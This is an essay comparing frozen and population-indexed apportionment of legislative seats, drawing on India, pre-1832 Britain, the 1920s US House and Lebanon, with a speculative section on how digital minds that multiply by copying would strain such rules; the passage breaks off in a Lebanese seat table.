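# Fixed or Population-Indexed Representation, and Populations That Can Grow by Copying

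## Fixed and indexed representation, and why copying matters

Apportionment is the division of seats or votes among a society's territories or groups. These rarely grow at the same pace, so the designers of an apportionment have to decide whether faster-growing groups should gain political power. Countries have chosen differently, and some have switched from one approach to the other.

Under frozen representation, each group keeps the share of seats that a past settlement gave it, however the population changes. The settlement may be a bargain that names the shares or a calculation from one old census that nobody repeats. Under indexed representation, officials recalculate the shares from each new count of the population. A group that has grown faster than the rest gains seats, and a group that has grown more slowly loses some, even if it has more members than before. A group's reward for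 growth is the extra seats or votes it gains by adding members, which is zero under a frozen rule.

An ordinary nationwide ballot is also indexed, because each new voter adds one vote to the total and the weight of every group shifts at the next election without a census or a commission. People notice the choice between fixed and indexed representation mainly where a law allocates blocks of seats in advance.

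Both definitions concern shares of seats, and a legislature can grow without changing those shares. India is considering this for its lower house, the Lok Sabha, whose seats are divided among the states by the 1971 census so as not to reward population growth. Onmanorama's *Delimitation Bill* (2026) describes a constitutional amendment that would give every state 50 per cent more seats while holding the proportions between states until 2051. The home minister defended the plan in the upper house on 3 December 2026, according to IANS's *No reduction in southern states' LS seats after delimitation* (2026). The southern state of Tamil Nadu now has 39 of the 543 seats, or 7.18 per cent. Under the amendment it would have 58 or 59 of about 815, which is still 7.18 per cent. In *Issues for Consideration*, a briefing from the Indian institute PRS Legislative Research, Surya and Sriram (2026) calculate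 that if the house grew by half and the seats followed the 2011 census instead, Tamil Nadu would have 48 seats, nine more than today, but its share would fall to 5.90 per cent.

### Base, trigger, formula and interval

Every rule for dividing seats contains four choices, and two rules that both look "proportional to population" can differ on all of them.

The base is the count from which officials calculate the shares. Choosing it means choosing a date and whom to count. *Delimitation After Defeat* (Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina, 2026) estimates that, if the Lok Sabha kept its present size, Tamil Nadu would have 32 seats based on the 2011 census and 29 based on the government's population projections for 2026. The Indian census counts everyone, including children, so residents who cannot vote still add to their state's claim to seats.

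The trigger for a recalculation may be a date or event fixed in law, such as the completion of each census, or a vote of the sitting legislature, whose members hold their seats under the old division. India's constitution originally tied readjustment to every census. A bill that failed in Parliament in April 2026 would have let legislators decide by ordinary law when to recalculate and which census to use. Surya and Sriram pointed out that a government with a simple majority could then have controlled both decisions.

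The formula turns counts into seats. India's constitution requires a similar ratio of people to seats in every state "so far as practicable", a phrase Mehrotra (2026) emphasizes in *Delimitation after 2026*. Exact proportion is impossible anyway because seats come in whole numbers. Using the same 2011 census, and without planning to change the size of the house, Surya and Sriram give Uttar Pradesh, the largest state, 89 seats, while Tillin and colleagues give it 88. Surya and Sriram round each state separately, for a total of 548 seats instead of 543. Tillin and colleagues update an older estimate made with the Webster method, which involves dividing every population by a common number, rounding to the nearest whole seat, and adjusting the common number until the seats add up to the size of the house. Some formulas depart from proportion on purpose. India guarantees small states at least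 one seat each, and the European Parliament uses degressive proportionality, under which larger countries get more seats than smaller ones but fewer per person.

Between recalculations, an indexed rule is in practice a fixed one, and the interval can be long. India is supposed to take a census every ten years, but its last was in 2011 and the next has a reference date of 1 March 2027, sixteen years later. Redrawing constituencies adds to the delay. The commission that last redrew India's began in 2002 and finished in 2008. How much the interval matters depends on how much the population can change in that time.

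### The representation ratio

Groups can be compared by their representation ratio, which is a group's share of seats divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means exact proportion. A group with a ratio of 1.2 has a fifth more seats than its proportional share, and a group with a ratio of 0.8 has a fifth fewer.

Tamil Nadu has 39 of India's 543 seats, or 7.18 per cent. In 1971 it had about 41.2 million of India's 548.2 million people, or 7.52 per cent, so the ratio of its seat share to its population share on that base is 0.96. By 2011 it had 72.1 million of 1,210.9 million people, or 5.96 per cent, which raises the ratio to about 1.2. Tamil Nadu went from slightly under-represented to clearly over-represented without gaining a seat, because its population grew by 75 per cent over those forty years while India's grew by 121 per cent.

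The same calculation for three northern states shows the opposite effect. The populations come from the Census of India, which recalculates older figures for the 2011 boundaries, and the ratios use unrounded numbers.

| State | Seats now | Share of seats | Share of population, 1971 | Ratio, 1971 | Share of population, 2011 | Ratio, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 7.18% | 7.52% | 0.96 | 5.96% | 1.21 |
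| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 14.73% | 15.30% | 0.96 | 16.50% | 0.89 |
| Bihar | 40 | 7.37% | 7.69% | 0.96 | 8.60% | 0.86 |
| Rajasthan | 25 | 4.60% | 4.70% | 0.98 | 5.66% | 0.81 |

Measured by 1971 population, the four states had almost equal ratios, all slightly below 1 because very small states and territories get more than their proportional share of seats. Lakshadweep, for example, had 64,473 people in 2011 and elects one member, a ratio of about 35. By 2011 the four states' ratios had diverged, and a member from Tamil Nadu represented 1.85 million people while a member from Uttar Pradesh represented 2.50 million.

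Malapportionment is the name for a lasting gap of this kind between shares of seats and shares of population. Political scientists usually measure it for a whole chamber with the Samuels-Snyder index: take the difference between each state's share of seats and its share of population, ignore the sign, add the differences up and halve the total. The halving is there because one state's surplus is always another's shortfall. Tillin and colleagues put the figure for the Lok Sabha at roughly 8 per cent, which amounts to about 44 seats in the wrong place by the standard of strict proportion. (Readers who go on to the Indian literature should watch the terms. Mehrotra uses "representation ratio" for people per seat relative to the national average, which turns the quantity upside down, so that a figure above 1 there means too few seats.)

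### Seats for places and seats for peoples

The seats in these examples belong to territories. Someone who moves from Bihar to Tamil Nadu adds to Tamil Nadu's population at the next census, and no official needs to ask about that person's ancestry or faith. Territories can grow very fast through migration alone. Chandigarh, a planned city that India built in the 1950s, grew from 24,261 people in 1951 to 119,881 in 1961.

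Other legislatures divide seats among peoples or religious communities. Lebanon allots its parliamentary seats to named Christian and Muslim denominations, and New Zealand has separate electorates for Māori, its indigenous people. Because these seats belong to a group rather than to all the residents of a district, the state needs a rule about who is a member, and the group's numbers change through births, deaths, conversion or enrolment. When seats are divided by territory, a fast-growing community shares the seats its growth brings with neighbours from other communities, but when seats belong to communities directly, one community's gain reduces the others' shares. India combines the two systems by dividing seats among states first and then reserving certain constituencies in which only members of the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, historically disadvantaged groups listed by law,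 may stand for election.

### Minds that run on computers

A digital mind is a possible mind that runs on a computer and has interests that matter for their own sake. The term covers quite different things, including a future AI system with experiences of its own and a detailed software emulation of a particular human being. Nobody has established that any existing system is a digital mind, and no AI system holds political representation today. The question of how to represent digital minds therefore arises only if such minds come to exist and have a claim to be represented. Some philosophers already think it is worth working out in advance, including Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who have written about what would happen to "one person, one vote" in a society that included digital minds.

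For anyone dividing up seats, these minds differ from humans in that they could multiply by copying. Someone can copy a program by duplicating a file and starting it on another machine, which can take minutes. Each running copy is an instance. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay that imagines people who exist as software, assumes that anyone could copy them instantly and accurately, and predicts that their population could grow explosively. The essay speculates about beings that do not exist, but its claim about copying rests on an ordinary property of software. Hardware limits this growth because every instance needs its own computing time and electricity. Once the existing computers are fully used, the number of instances can rise only as fast as someone builds more computers.

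Human populations, by contrast, take decades to double. The Census of India recorded 238 million people in 1901, and the population did not double until the 1960s. Even at the much faster growth rate of 1971 to 2011, doubling took about 35 years.

Suppose a society has 90 human beings, 10 digital minds and a parliament of 100 seats, divided 90 to 10. The digital minds then double their number ten times, to 10,240, while the human population stays the same. This would take some 350 years at India's pace since 1971, but software with enough spare computers could do it in an afternoon. If the society indexes its seats and counts every instance, the digital minds now hold 99 seats and the 90 human beings hold one. If it has frozen the seats, the human beings still hold 90 of them with less than 1 per cent of the population, a representation ratio above 100, while the digital minds' ratio has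 dropped to about 0.1. Neither result resembles anything in the Indian table, where the ratios moved by about 7 per cent (Uttar Pradesh) to about 26 per cent (Tamil Nadu) over forty years.

Copying also complicates the choices within the rule, starting with who counts toward the population base. In the scenario that Cold Takes describes, a digital person might make hundreds of temporary copies to try different approaches to a problem, keep only the most successful one, and copy that one again. Some copies might run thousands of times faster than a human brain, and others very slowly to save money. A census would find hundreds of residents on one day and perhaps one on the next. Whoever designs the count has to decide whether a paused copy is a member, and whether a thousand identical copies are a thousand members or one. Dividing seats by territory also gets harder, since a digital person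 can run wherever there is a suitable computer and can easily move to another.

Current law provides no basis for representing AI systems. Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems are objects everywhere that courts or legislatures have ruled on the matter. When a self-driving car causes an injury, for instance, courts look for a responsible driver, manufacturer or other person. In 2024 Utah's legislature went further and expressly provided that AI systems are not legal persons.

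A government that wanted to change this could choose between two quite different kinds of person. Corporations are fictional persons. Lawmakers create them for convenience, decide which rights they have, and can dissolve them. Human beings are natural persons, whose basic rights the law recognises but does not grant. Alexander and colleagues insist that a fictional person cannot be "upgraded" by degrees into a natural one. They think object status suits current systems. They tentatively favour recognising some much more advanced and human-like systems as natural persons because, they argue, the law would otherwise contradict itself. They avoid resting the case on whether such systems can suffer.

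Recognition of either kind would not settle the question of political representation. A company is a legal person but cannot vote in parliamentary elections in most countries. A child is a natural person and counts towards the number of seats her area gets, but she cannot vote either.

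## Seats left unchanged in Britain before 1832 and in the US Congress after 1920

India's legislators deliberately froze the states' shares of seats. In Britain before 1832 and the United States during the 1920s, the shares stayed the same without anyone adopting a freeze. Seats could move only if sitting legislators voted for it, and many of them stood to lose.

### English boroughs and their charters

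In 1830 the House of Commons had 658 members, of whom 402 sat for English boroughs. A borough was a town, or a former town, with the right to elect its own members. Each had its own boundaries and rules about who could vote. *A balancing Act?*, a chapter of Martin Spychal's book on the 1832 reform, traces these largely to royal charters granted since the Middle Ages. Most boroughs elected two members whatever their size.

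The medieval list of boroughs had changed as towns rose and fell. Old Salisbury, a declining hill town, sent no members for some time after 1306, and Wiltshire's seats in that period closely matched its real towns, according to British History Online's *The Commons of Wiltshire in medieval parliaments*. Surrey History Centre's *Electoral areas in the parliamentary boroughs in Surrey* explains that townspeople did not always want seats, because they saw sending members as an expense. Seats later became valuable, and Tudor monarchs gave them to 70 more boroughs. The last borough added was Newark, in 1661. Grampound, which lost its seats in 1821, was the only English borough to do so between 1661 and 1832, according to *Reform Act 1832* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

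Old Salisbury got its seats back and kept them although its inhabitants had moved with their cathedral to the new city of Salisbury. Under the name Old Sarum, it became the best-known "rotten borough", a constituency with hardly any voters. ECPPEC's *Rotten Boroughs*, from a Newcastle University project on elections of the period, finds no more than eleven voters there at any time from the eighteenth century on. In 1830 *The Times* described mounds of earth, some bushes and a crop of wheat and barley, but no houses. The right to vote was attached to particular plots of land, so whoever owned the plots chose the members. The Pitt family owned all of them from 1754 to 1790. An Irish earl bought control in 1802, and two of his cousins represented the borough from 1820 until Parliament abolished it.

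Dunwich, a port in Suffolk, had lost much of its land to the sea. Its 32 voters still elected two members of Parliament, according to History Learning Site, a schools website and not a strong source. The same page lists seven voters for Gatton in Surrey, which had 146 inhabitants in 1831 and also had two members. Gatton had never been much of a town, and the parish history on British History Online concludes that a landlord must have controlled its elections from the first, in 1450.

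In the debates of 1831, the historian and MP Thomas Macaulay contrasted Old Sarum, which had two members and no inhabitants, with Manchester, which had 200,000 inhabitants and no members (quoted in Cowie, *Old Sarum*). Old Sarum's representation ratio was therefore infinite. Manchester's was zero, unless we count a share of Lancashire's two members, whom its wealthier residents could help elect. Leeds, Birmingham and London's Tower Hamlets district, which had 233,000 people, also had no members of their own. The county of Wiltshire then had 34 members for about 1,200 electors, according to the Victoria County History's *Parliamentary history since 1832* (1957). By 1951 it had five members for about 247,000 electors.

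### Arguments for leaving the seats alone

Robert Inglis, who sat for Oxford University, told the Commons in March 1831 that the "absence of symmetry" in the electoral map was a strength. He argued that this mixture of constituencies let in landowners, lawyers, merchants, colonial traders and holders of government debt, so that Parliament represented the people's interests more completely than any earlier assembly. He feared that reform would give too many seats to trade and manufacturing and ruin agriculture. In his view, Parliament should balance different kinds of interest, so population was the wrong basis for allocating seats.

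An older argument, virtual representation, addressed the towns that had no MPs. Its supporters held that an MP represents the whole nation, not the place that elects him, so Manchester was represented by MPs who knew its trade. They developed the theory in the 1760s to answer American colonists who refused to pay taxes to a Parliament they did not elect. Spychal reports that it described English practice fairly well. Most people lived within a few miles of some MP's property, and MPs with business ties to an unrepresented town looked after its needs. The share of MPs with commercial connections also rose from one in nine before 1761 to one in four by 1832, although no seats were moved. The theory failed for the Americans because few MPs had visible links with the colonies. Virtual representation worked only for groups that already had ties to MPs, and groups without such ties had no vote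 they could use to gain them.

George Canning, briefly prime minister in 1827, had defended the system while conceding that it was full of absurdities. He thought it unwise to change, in the name of theory, an institution that people were satisfied with. Lord John Russell, who introduced the government's reform bill on 1 March 1831, said he had always felt the weight of this argument. According to Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates, he replied that it depended on public satisfaction, and the public no longer had any confidence in the House. Russell said it would be easier to move the factories of Leeds and Manchester to Gatton and Old Sarum than to restore that confidence.

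The owners of boroughs also treated their seats as property. *The Spectator* reported in January 1831 that seats in certain constituencies were regularly sold, for £1,000 if a Parliament was near its end and for £4,000 or £5,000 if it was new. Russell answered the claim that seats were property by quoting an opponent, Robert Peel. Two years earlier Peel had taken the vote from 200,000 small freeholders in Ireland, on the ground that a vote was a public trust which Parliament could withdraw in the public interest. Russell asked whether Parliament could do that to Irish peasants and still be unable to take away a lord's power to nominate the members for Gatton.

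Many defenders of the old seats had a personal stake. In 1783 John Luttrell opposed a plan for more county members while sitting for Stockbridge, a borough that Russell proposed to abolish in 1831. When the Commons voted on the revised bill in July 1831, Hansard printed an analysis of the minority. Of the 191 English and Welsh members who opposed the bill, 160 sat for places that it would abolish, reduce or open to more voters, and the largest group of these was the 77 members from boroughs marked for abolition. The analysis uses the label "direct interest", which suits the reformers' case, and covers only the bill's opponents. The boroughs marked for abolition had more than a hundred seats, so some of their members must have supported the bill or stayed away.

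### The crisis of 1830 to 1832

In November 1830 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, announced that the representative system had the country's full confidence. He had to resign within days. His successor, Earl Grey, led a government committed to reform.

Russell's bill used the 1821 census. Boroughs with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants would lose all their members, and other boroughs with fewer than 4,000 would keep one. Russell named 60 boroughs in the first group and 47 in the second. He explained that ministers had considered letting some of the smallest boroughs keep one member, but preferred a single cut-off so that nobody could accuse them of favouritism.

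The bill passed its second reading in March by one vote and then met opposition in committee. Grey called an election, which reformers won heavily. In October 1831 the House of Lords rejected a second version, and riots broke out in several cities. The Lords obstructed a third version in May 1832, Grey resigned, and Wellington tried and failed to form a government. Grey returned to office with the king's promise to create as many new peers as the bill needed to pass. Most of its opponents in the Lords then stayed away, and the bill became law on 7 June.

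By then the government had abandoned the plain headcount. Thomas Drummond, an army engineer who ran the commission on constituency boundaries, ranked the small boroughs by their houses and the taxes they paid. Members soon disputed his figures. According to Hansard, one complained in February 1832 that Helston in Cornwall stood 84th on the list, and so would lose a member, only because Drummond had left out £75 of tax from which the borough was exempt on account of cavalry horses. He said that including this sum would move Helston to 87th or 88th and let it keep both members. The final Act, reproduced by The Peel Web, still left Helston with only one.

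The 56 boroughs in Schedule A of the Act lost 111 members, the 30 in Schedule B lost one each, and Weymouth lost two of its four, according to The Victorian Web. Of these 143 seats, Parliament gave 65 to counties, 44 to 22 larger towns, including Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds, and one each to 21 smaller towns. The landed interest that Inglis had worried about did well. Salmon (2025), in *The 1832 Reform Act*, counts 82 English county members before the Act and 144 after it, a gain of 62, compared with 63 members for new industrial boroughs.

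Seats remained very unequal after 1832. Officials had to extend fifty English boroughs into the surrounding countryside to give each at least 300 qualified voters. Spychal's *The Droitwich dilemma* describes how Droitwich, in Worcestershire, grew from 2.7 to 34.7 square miles. It then elected one member, while the far more populous Manchester elected two. Many boroughs controlled by patrons also survived. The electorate rose from about 11 to 18 per cent of adult men across the United Kingdom, but new residence rules and registration fees shut out many existing voters. In the boroughs, Salmon counts at least one person who lost the vote for every three who gained it. The electorate of Maldon, in Essex, fell from more than 3,000 to 716.

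Parliament also set no rule for the next adjustment. Spychal takes a chapter title from a remark that the redrawing of the boundaries "is intended to last for a century". The towns kept growing, and in 1867 another Parliament had to vote on its own members' seats.

### The US House after the census of 1920

The United States began with indexed representation. Its Constitution requires a census every ten years and divides the seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population. But until 1929, Congress normally had to pass a new law after each census before seats could move between states. These laws were disputed from the start. The census historian Margo Anderson, quoted on the American history website Bunk, points out that the first presidential veto was of an apportionment bill.

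Congress made reapportionment votes easier by enlarging the House. Napolio and Jenkins (2023), in *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment*, describe a norm of doing this after each census so that no state lost a seat. The House grew from 105 members after the first census to 433 after the thirteenth, in 1910, and shrank only once, in the 1840s. Slow-growing states lost part of their share, but few members lost their seats as a result. The admission of Arizona and New Mexico brought the total to 435. By then the members' individual desks no longer fitted in the chamber, newspapers complained of an inefficient Congress, and two former Speakers wanted a smaller House.

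The census of 1920 found more people in urban than in rural places for the first time, though the bureau counted any place of 2,500 people as urban. In a House of 435, eleven states were due to lose seats: Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, Rhode Island and Vermont. Missouri would lose two and the others one each. California was owed three more, Michigan and Ohio two each, and Connecticut, New Jersey, North Carolina, Texas and Washington one each. Sparing all eleven states would have taken a House of 483. (Napolio and Jenkins write of an increase of 60 seats, but the bill they list had 483, which is 48 more.)

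Members raised many objections, and some of them contradicted one another:

- Some said the count was wrong. Officials had taken the census in January, when farm roads were bad and many farm workers had winter or wartime jobs in the cities, so rural members believed it had missed their people.
- Ira Hersey of Maine complained that the seats would go to large cities whose growth came mainly from "large alien populations".
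- Others wanted to cut the representation of the southern states, which kept most Black citizens from voting. The Fourteenth Amendment provides for such a penalty. A related proposal would have counted only people who had voted in the last election.
- Clifton McArthur of Oregon opposed a bigger House because he thought each member would feel less responsible and leave more to the party leaders.

Experts also disagreed about the formula. Walter Willcox of Cornell favoured the Webster method, which rounds at the halfway point. Edward Huntington of Harvard favoured "equal proportions", which helps small states slightly because it rounds up a little sooner, giving a state its second seat at an entitlement of 1.41 instead of 1.5. Vermont's exact entitlement in 1920 was about 1.46 seats, so it would have kept its second seat under Huntington's method and lost it under Willcox's. Equal proportions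 would have given Vermont, Rhode Island and New Mexico one more seat each than the Webster method, and New York, North Carolina and Virginia one fewer each.

### Eight votes and the bargain of 1929

Napolio and Jenkins analysed eight House votes that the historian Charles Eagles had identified in *Democracy Delayed* (1990), which uses the reapportionment dispute to test how far conflict between city and countryside explains the politics of the 1920s. For each vote, they estimated how a member's state, party and district affected the choice, holding the other factors constant. The last column compares members from states due to lose seats with members from states due to gain them.

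| Date | Question before the House | Yes–No | Members from losing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 1921 | Cut a proposed House of 483 to 435 | 276–83 | 68 points less likely to vote yes |
| 14 October 1921 | Send a bill for 460 seats back to committee | 172–168 | 68 points less likely |
| 8 April 1926 | Force a bill for 435 seats out of committee | 92–270 | 65 points less likely |
| 2 March 1927 | Suspend the rules and pass a bill for 435 | 187–199 | 68 points less likely |
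| 18 May 1928 | Take up a bill for 435, using the 1930 census | 296–49 | 24 points less likely |
| 18 May 1928 | Send that bill back to committee | 200–179 | 84 points more likely |
| 11 January 1929 | Send it back again | 151–245 | 70 points more likely |
| 6 June 1929 | Pass a bill for 435, using the 1930 census | 282–112 | 64 points less likely |

On each of these questions, members from losing states leaned towards the answer that protected their seats. They even wanted the bill for 460 seats to go forward, since a House of that size would have spared all their states except Maine and Missouri from losing seats. Napolio and Jenkins also pool the eight votes and report that members from losing states were 38 points less likely to support reapportionment. This figure obscures some of the members' self-protective voting, because the coding counts a vote to send a bill back to committee as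 support on two occasions and a vote against taking up a bill as support on another. The separate estimates are therefore better evidence.

Members from states that would neither gain nor lose seats were also less supportive than members from gaining states, by 21 to 47 points on five of the last six votes. They had no seats to gain and faced a bigger fight.

The U.S. Census Bureau blames the failure to reapportion after 1920 on a Congress full of rural politicians who stood to lose influence, and VoterVoice's *Historical Highlights*, a copy of the House's own account, describes a battle between rural and urban factions. Napolio and Jenkins found no separate effect of a district's population density once they had accounted for the state's prospects and the member's party. The rural explanation could still be true, because it overlaps with theirs: most of the states due to lose seats were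 rural, and a member could both dislike cities and fear for his seat. But the finding suggests that talk about immigrants and cities moved few votes by itself.

The House passed a reapportionment bill in January 1921, after cutting the proposed number of seats to 435, but the Senate let it lapse when the session ended in March. The bill for 460 seats failed by four votes in October. In 1926 supporters argued that the Constitution obliged the House to take the matter up, and lost by almost three to one. The 1927 motion needed a two-thirds majority and got less than half the votes. Early in 1929 the House passed a bill based on the coming 1930 census, but the Senate again adjourned without voting on it. Congress returned to the question in a special session that spring. The Senate passed a bill, the House followed on 6 June, and it became law on 18 June 1929.

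In January, Edward Fenn of Connecticut had made the bill easier to accept. Since the 1870s, federal law had required state legislatures to draw districts of roughly equal population, and Fenn removed that requirement from his bill, along with the rules that districts be compact and connected. A member whose state lost a seat could now hope that friends in the legislature would draw a safe district for him. Consistent with this explanation, Republicans from states with a friendly legislature were 23 points more likely to vote for the final bill than those from states with a hostile one. Republicans from states where each party held one chamber were 47 points more likely, which fits the explanation less well because a divided legislature could promise them little. The law also kept the House at 435 seats and assigned the apportionment calculation after each later census to the executive branch.

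During the delay, the presidential elections of 1924 and 1928 still used the 1910 census, because a state's electoral votes depend on its seats in Congress. About 15 per cent of the House's recorded votes in the decade had margins smaller than the number of seats that should have moved. Napolio and Jenkins say only that these votes might have gone differently, since nobody can know who would have won the new seats. Legislatures with no new seats to hand out also had little reason to redraw districts. Campaigns & Elections' *Reapportionment Then and Now* reports a Michigan district with 1.35 million people at a time when ten of Missouri's sixteen districts had fewer than 180,000 each.

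### What the two cases share

In both countries, reallocating seats required a vote in a legislature elected under the old allocation, which helped keep that allocation in place. The places that stood to gain seats were underrepresented: Manchester had no member of its own in the Commons, and California had eleven House seats when it was owed fourteen. The states due to lose seats had more than their share.

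Waiting also made the eventual correction larger and gave more people a reason to resist it. Twelve seats should have moved between states after the 1920 census. After the 1930 census, 27 moved, and California went from 11 members to 20. In Britain the backlog reached 143 seats, and clearing it took an election, riots and a threat to create enough new peers to pass the reform in the House of Lords. The US House instead accepted a bargain that compensated the losers. If members of a society could multiply in days, a rule that waits for sitting legislators to agree would in effect freeze the seats, even if everyone who wrote it had meant them to follow the population.

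Two cases cannot show that self-interest caused the delay, even though the votes fit that explanation. Inglis may have believed what he said about agriculture, and a member from Vermont had reasons of local pride as well as ambition to defend his state's second seat. Americans in the 1920s were also fighting over Prohibition and immigration, and British reformers wanted wider voting rights and an end to bribery as much as they wanted new seats for Manchester. Historians also remember these episodes because they went wrong. Under the same Constitution, Congress had reapportioned its seats after all thirteen earlier censuses, with members voting on their own seats each time, so a legislative trigger does not always produce a freeze. Adding seats had made those earlier votes bearable, and in 1920 members had lost that option.

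## Lebanon's seats and the census of 1932

The leaders of Lebanon's religious communities agreed on fixed shares of seats, first in 1943 and then, on different terms, in 1989. In Britain before 1832 and the United States in the 1920s, by contrast, seats were not reallocated because legislators could not agree on how to do it. The 1943 agreement drew on a census taken in 1932, and Lebanon has not held another since.

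### Who counted as Lebanese

France governed Lebanon under an international mandate from 1920 to 1943. In 1920, the French general Henri Gouraud added the coastal cities, the Bekaa plain and part of the south to the old Ottoman province of Mount Lebanon. According to Jaulin (2009), in *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, Christians made up at least two-thirds of the old province and about half of the enlarged country. The largest Christian community was the Maronites, an eastern Catholic church with old ties to France. The Muslim total included Sunnis, Shiites and the Druze, whose faith grew out of Shiite Islam.

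The constitution of 1926 divided power among the communities in proportion to their numbers. Henry de Jouvenel, the French high commissioner, considered this arrangement temporary. It made each community's power depend on a census, and the result of a census depended on whether emigrants were counted. About a quarter of Mount Lebanon's people had left for the Americas, Europe and Egypt, mostly because silk farming no longer paid, and most of them were Christians. In the 1921 census, officials had counted residents and the emigrants who paid Lebanese taxes, about 40 per cent of all emigrants. Including these emigrants raised the Christian share from 50.8 to 53.4 per cent. Muslim leaders who rejected the new borders had called for a boycott of that census.

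By 1930 some Muslim politicians wanted a new count, hoping that it would lead to a more even division of power. Officials carried it out early in 1932, rather chaotically. One Muslim leader urged Shiites and Druze to register as Sunnis, and another wanted to register as Syrian. Jaulin gives these results from the official gazette:

| Community | Residents | Share of residents | Emigrants | Share of residents and emigrants |
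|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maronites | 227,800 | 28.7% | 123,397 | 33.5% |
| Greek Orthodox | 77,312 | 9.7% | 57,031 | 12.8% |
| Greek Catholics | 46,709 | 5.9% | 29,627 | 7.3% |
| Other Christians | 45,125 | 5.7% | 5,789 | 4.9% |
| **All Christians** | 396,946 | 50.0% | 215,844 | 58.5% |
| Sunnis | 178,100 | 22.5% | 17,205 | 18.6% |
| Shiites | 155,035 | 19.5% | 11,510 | 15.9% |
| Druze | 53,334 | 6.7% | 8,750 | 5.9% |
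| **All Muslims** | 386,469 | 48.7% | 37,465 | 40.4% |
| Jews and others | 9,981 | 1.3% | 1,678 | 1.1% |

Christians outnumbered Muslims by only 10,477 among residents, but by almost 189,000 when emigrants were included. Christian leaders argued that emigrants were full citizens whose money enriched the country, and Muslim leaders answered that most emigrants paid no tax. The Maronite patriarch also complained that officials had registered Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese, while Muslim leaders objected to the registration of Armenian refugees. Without the 31,992 Armenian residents, Muslims would have outnumbered Christians.

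According to Rania Maktabi's *The Lebanese Census of 1932 Revisited* (1999), officials did not count an unknown number of people who had lived in Lebanon for generations, and these people therefore lost their claim to citizenship. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada quotes her study in a report on stateless Bedouin. The census decree allowed officials to count Bedouin only if they normally lived in Lebanon for more than six months, and many Sunni Bedouin could not prove how long they stayed. Courts later treated the decree as a source of citizenship law, and applicants for citizenship still have to show that their family appears in the census.

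Maktabi concludes that Muslims were the majority from the start. She writes that "there was no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance", in a passage quoted in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*. The published results, however, show no Muslim majority among residents. For Muslims to have outnumbered Christians, officials must have missed at least 10,478 more Muslims than Christians, or registered too many Christians. The gap is about 1.3 per cent of the residents they counted, so a modest error would be enough, but nobody knows how many people they missed.

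### Six seats to five

Lebanese politicians could choose among several population counts from the 1932 census. If they had divided 55 seats between Christians and Muslims in proportion to residents alone, Christians would have received 28 seats and Muslims 27. Counting every emigrant as well would have given them 33 and 22. The government also had figures that covered residents and, in effect, only those emigrants who had left after 30 August 1924, when Lebanese nationality came into being. These would have given 30 and 25.

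Charles Debbas, who headed the government after the census, leaned towards the smaller population base because he wanted Muslim leaders to take part in Lebanese politics. He ruled that emigrants who had left before the 1924 date could have Lebanese nationality only if they returned permanently. A 1934 election law then allowed emigrants on the electoral rolls only if they paid taxes. Officials used these rolls to calculate each community's seats.

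Ayoub Tabet, whom the French put in charge of the state in 1943, reversed this. He dropped the tax condition, admitted all the emigrants who had formally claimed Lebanese nationality, and gave Christians 32 seats and Muslims 22, compared with 22 and 20 in the previous chamber. Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the coming election and turned to Egypt and Iraq for help. The Egyptian prime minister and the French general Georges Catroux agreed on 29 seats to 24. Edward Spears, the British representative, then suggested a ratio of six to five, or 30 seats to 25, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants. That ratio applied until 1989. Jaulin argues from this history that politicians can shape population figures to fit a political agreement, although most people assume that the agreement is based on the figures.

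That summer Béchara al-Khoury, a Maronite, and Riad al-Solh, a Sunni, also reached an unwritten agreement known as the National Pact. Khoury became president and Solh prime minister. Under the Pact the president is always a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shiite. The six-to-five ratio applied to government posts and the civil service as well as seats.

Nobody held the census that Spears had in mind. In 1946 a Sunni movement, the Najjadeh, demanded one, and Pierre Gemayel, who led the Christian Phalanges, answered that it would have to include the emigrants. Khoury, recalling the outcry over Tabet's seats, kept putting it off and refused to reopen the ratio. According to Country Studies, the government's statisticians published population totals but no breakdown by sect after the 1950s. The war then made a census impossible in the 1970s and 1980s. Both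 sides had reason to fear a census, since one limited to residents threatened the Christians' majority of seats and one that included all emigrants could have enlarged it.

### Equal halves

By 1972 parliament had 99 seats, 54 for Christians and 45 for Muslims, which was still six to five. Civil war broke out in 1975, and in 1989 Lebanese deputies meeting at Taif, in Saudi Arabia, agreed on terms to end it. The agreement, reproduced in UN Peacemaker's *Taif Accords* (2024), divides the seats equally between Christians and Muslims, then proportionately among the denominations within each half. It also raised the number of seats to 108, so Christians kept their 54 and Muslims gained nine. Enlarging the chamber avoided taking seats from either side, as it had in the US House before 1920.

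The negotiators did not order a new census. The equal split between Christians and Muslims did not require one, and the negotiators did not specify what figures to use for the proportional division within each half. Parliament wrote the new shares into the constitution in 1990, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord*. The chamber has had 128 seats since the 1992 election, 64 for each half. The accord also gave executive power to the cabinet, so the Maronite president lost much of his authority.

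The equal division of seats between Christians and Muslims is formally temporary but still in force. It applies until parliament passes an election law without sectarian quotas, and the accord provides for a national council to plan the end of sectarian politics.

Holding half the seats did not give Christians half the power. In Lebanon, as in India's reserved constituencies, each seat is reserved for candidates from one group, but all voters in the district choose among them. The political scientist Elizabeth Picard, whom Jaulin cites, observed that Muslim voters elected most of the Christian deputies because of how the government drew the districts in 1992 and 1996. Christians therefore could not use their seats to block decisions, even though they appeared to have enough of them to do so.

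### How far the population has moved

The Beirut research firm Information International has published most of the available estimates. *The Lebanese and Their Sects*, from the firm's magazine, *The Monthly*, gives the number of registered citizens in each sect in 2006. The table compares these figures with the current seats.

| Community | Seats | Share of seats | Share of registered citizens, 2006 | Representation ratio |
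|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maronites | 34 | 26.6% | 19.2% | 1.38 |
| Greek Orthodox | 14 | 10.9% | 6.8% | 1.61 |
| Greek Catholics | 8 | 6.3% | 4.5% | 1.40 |
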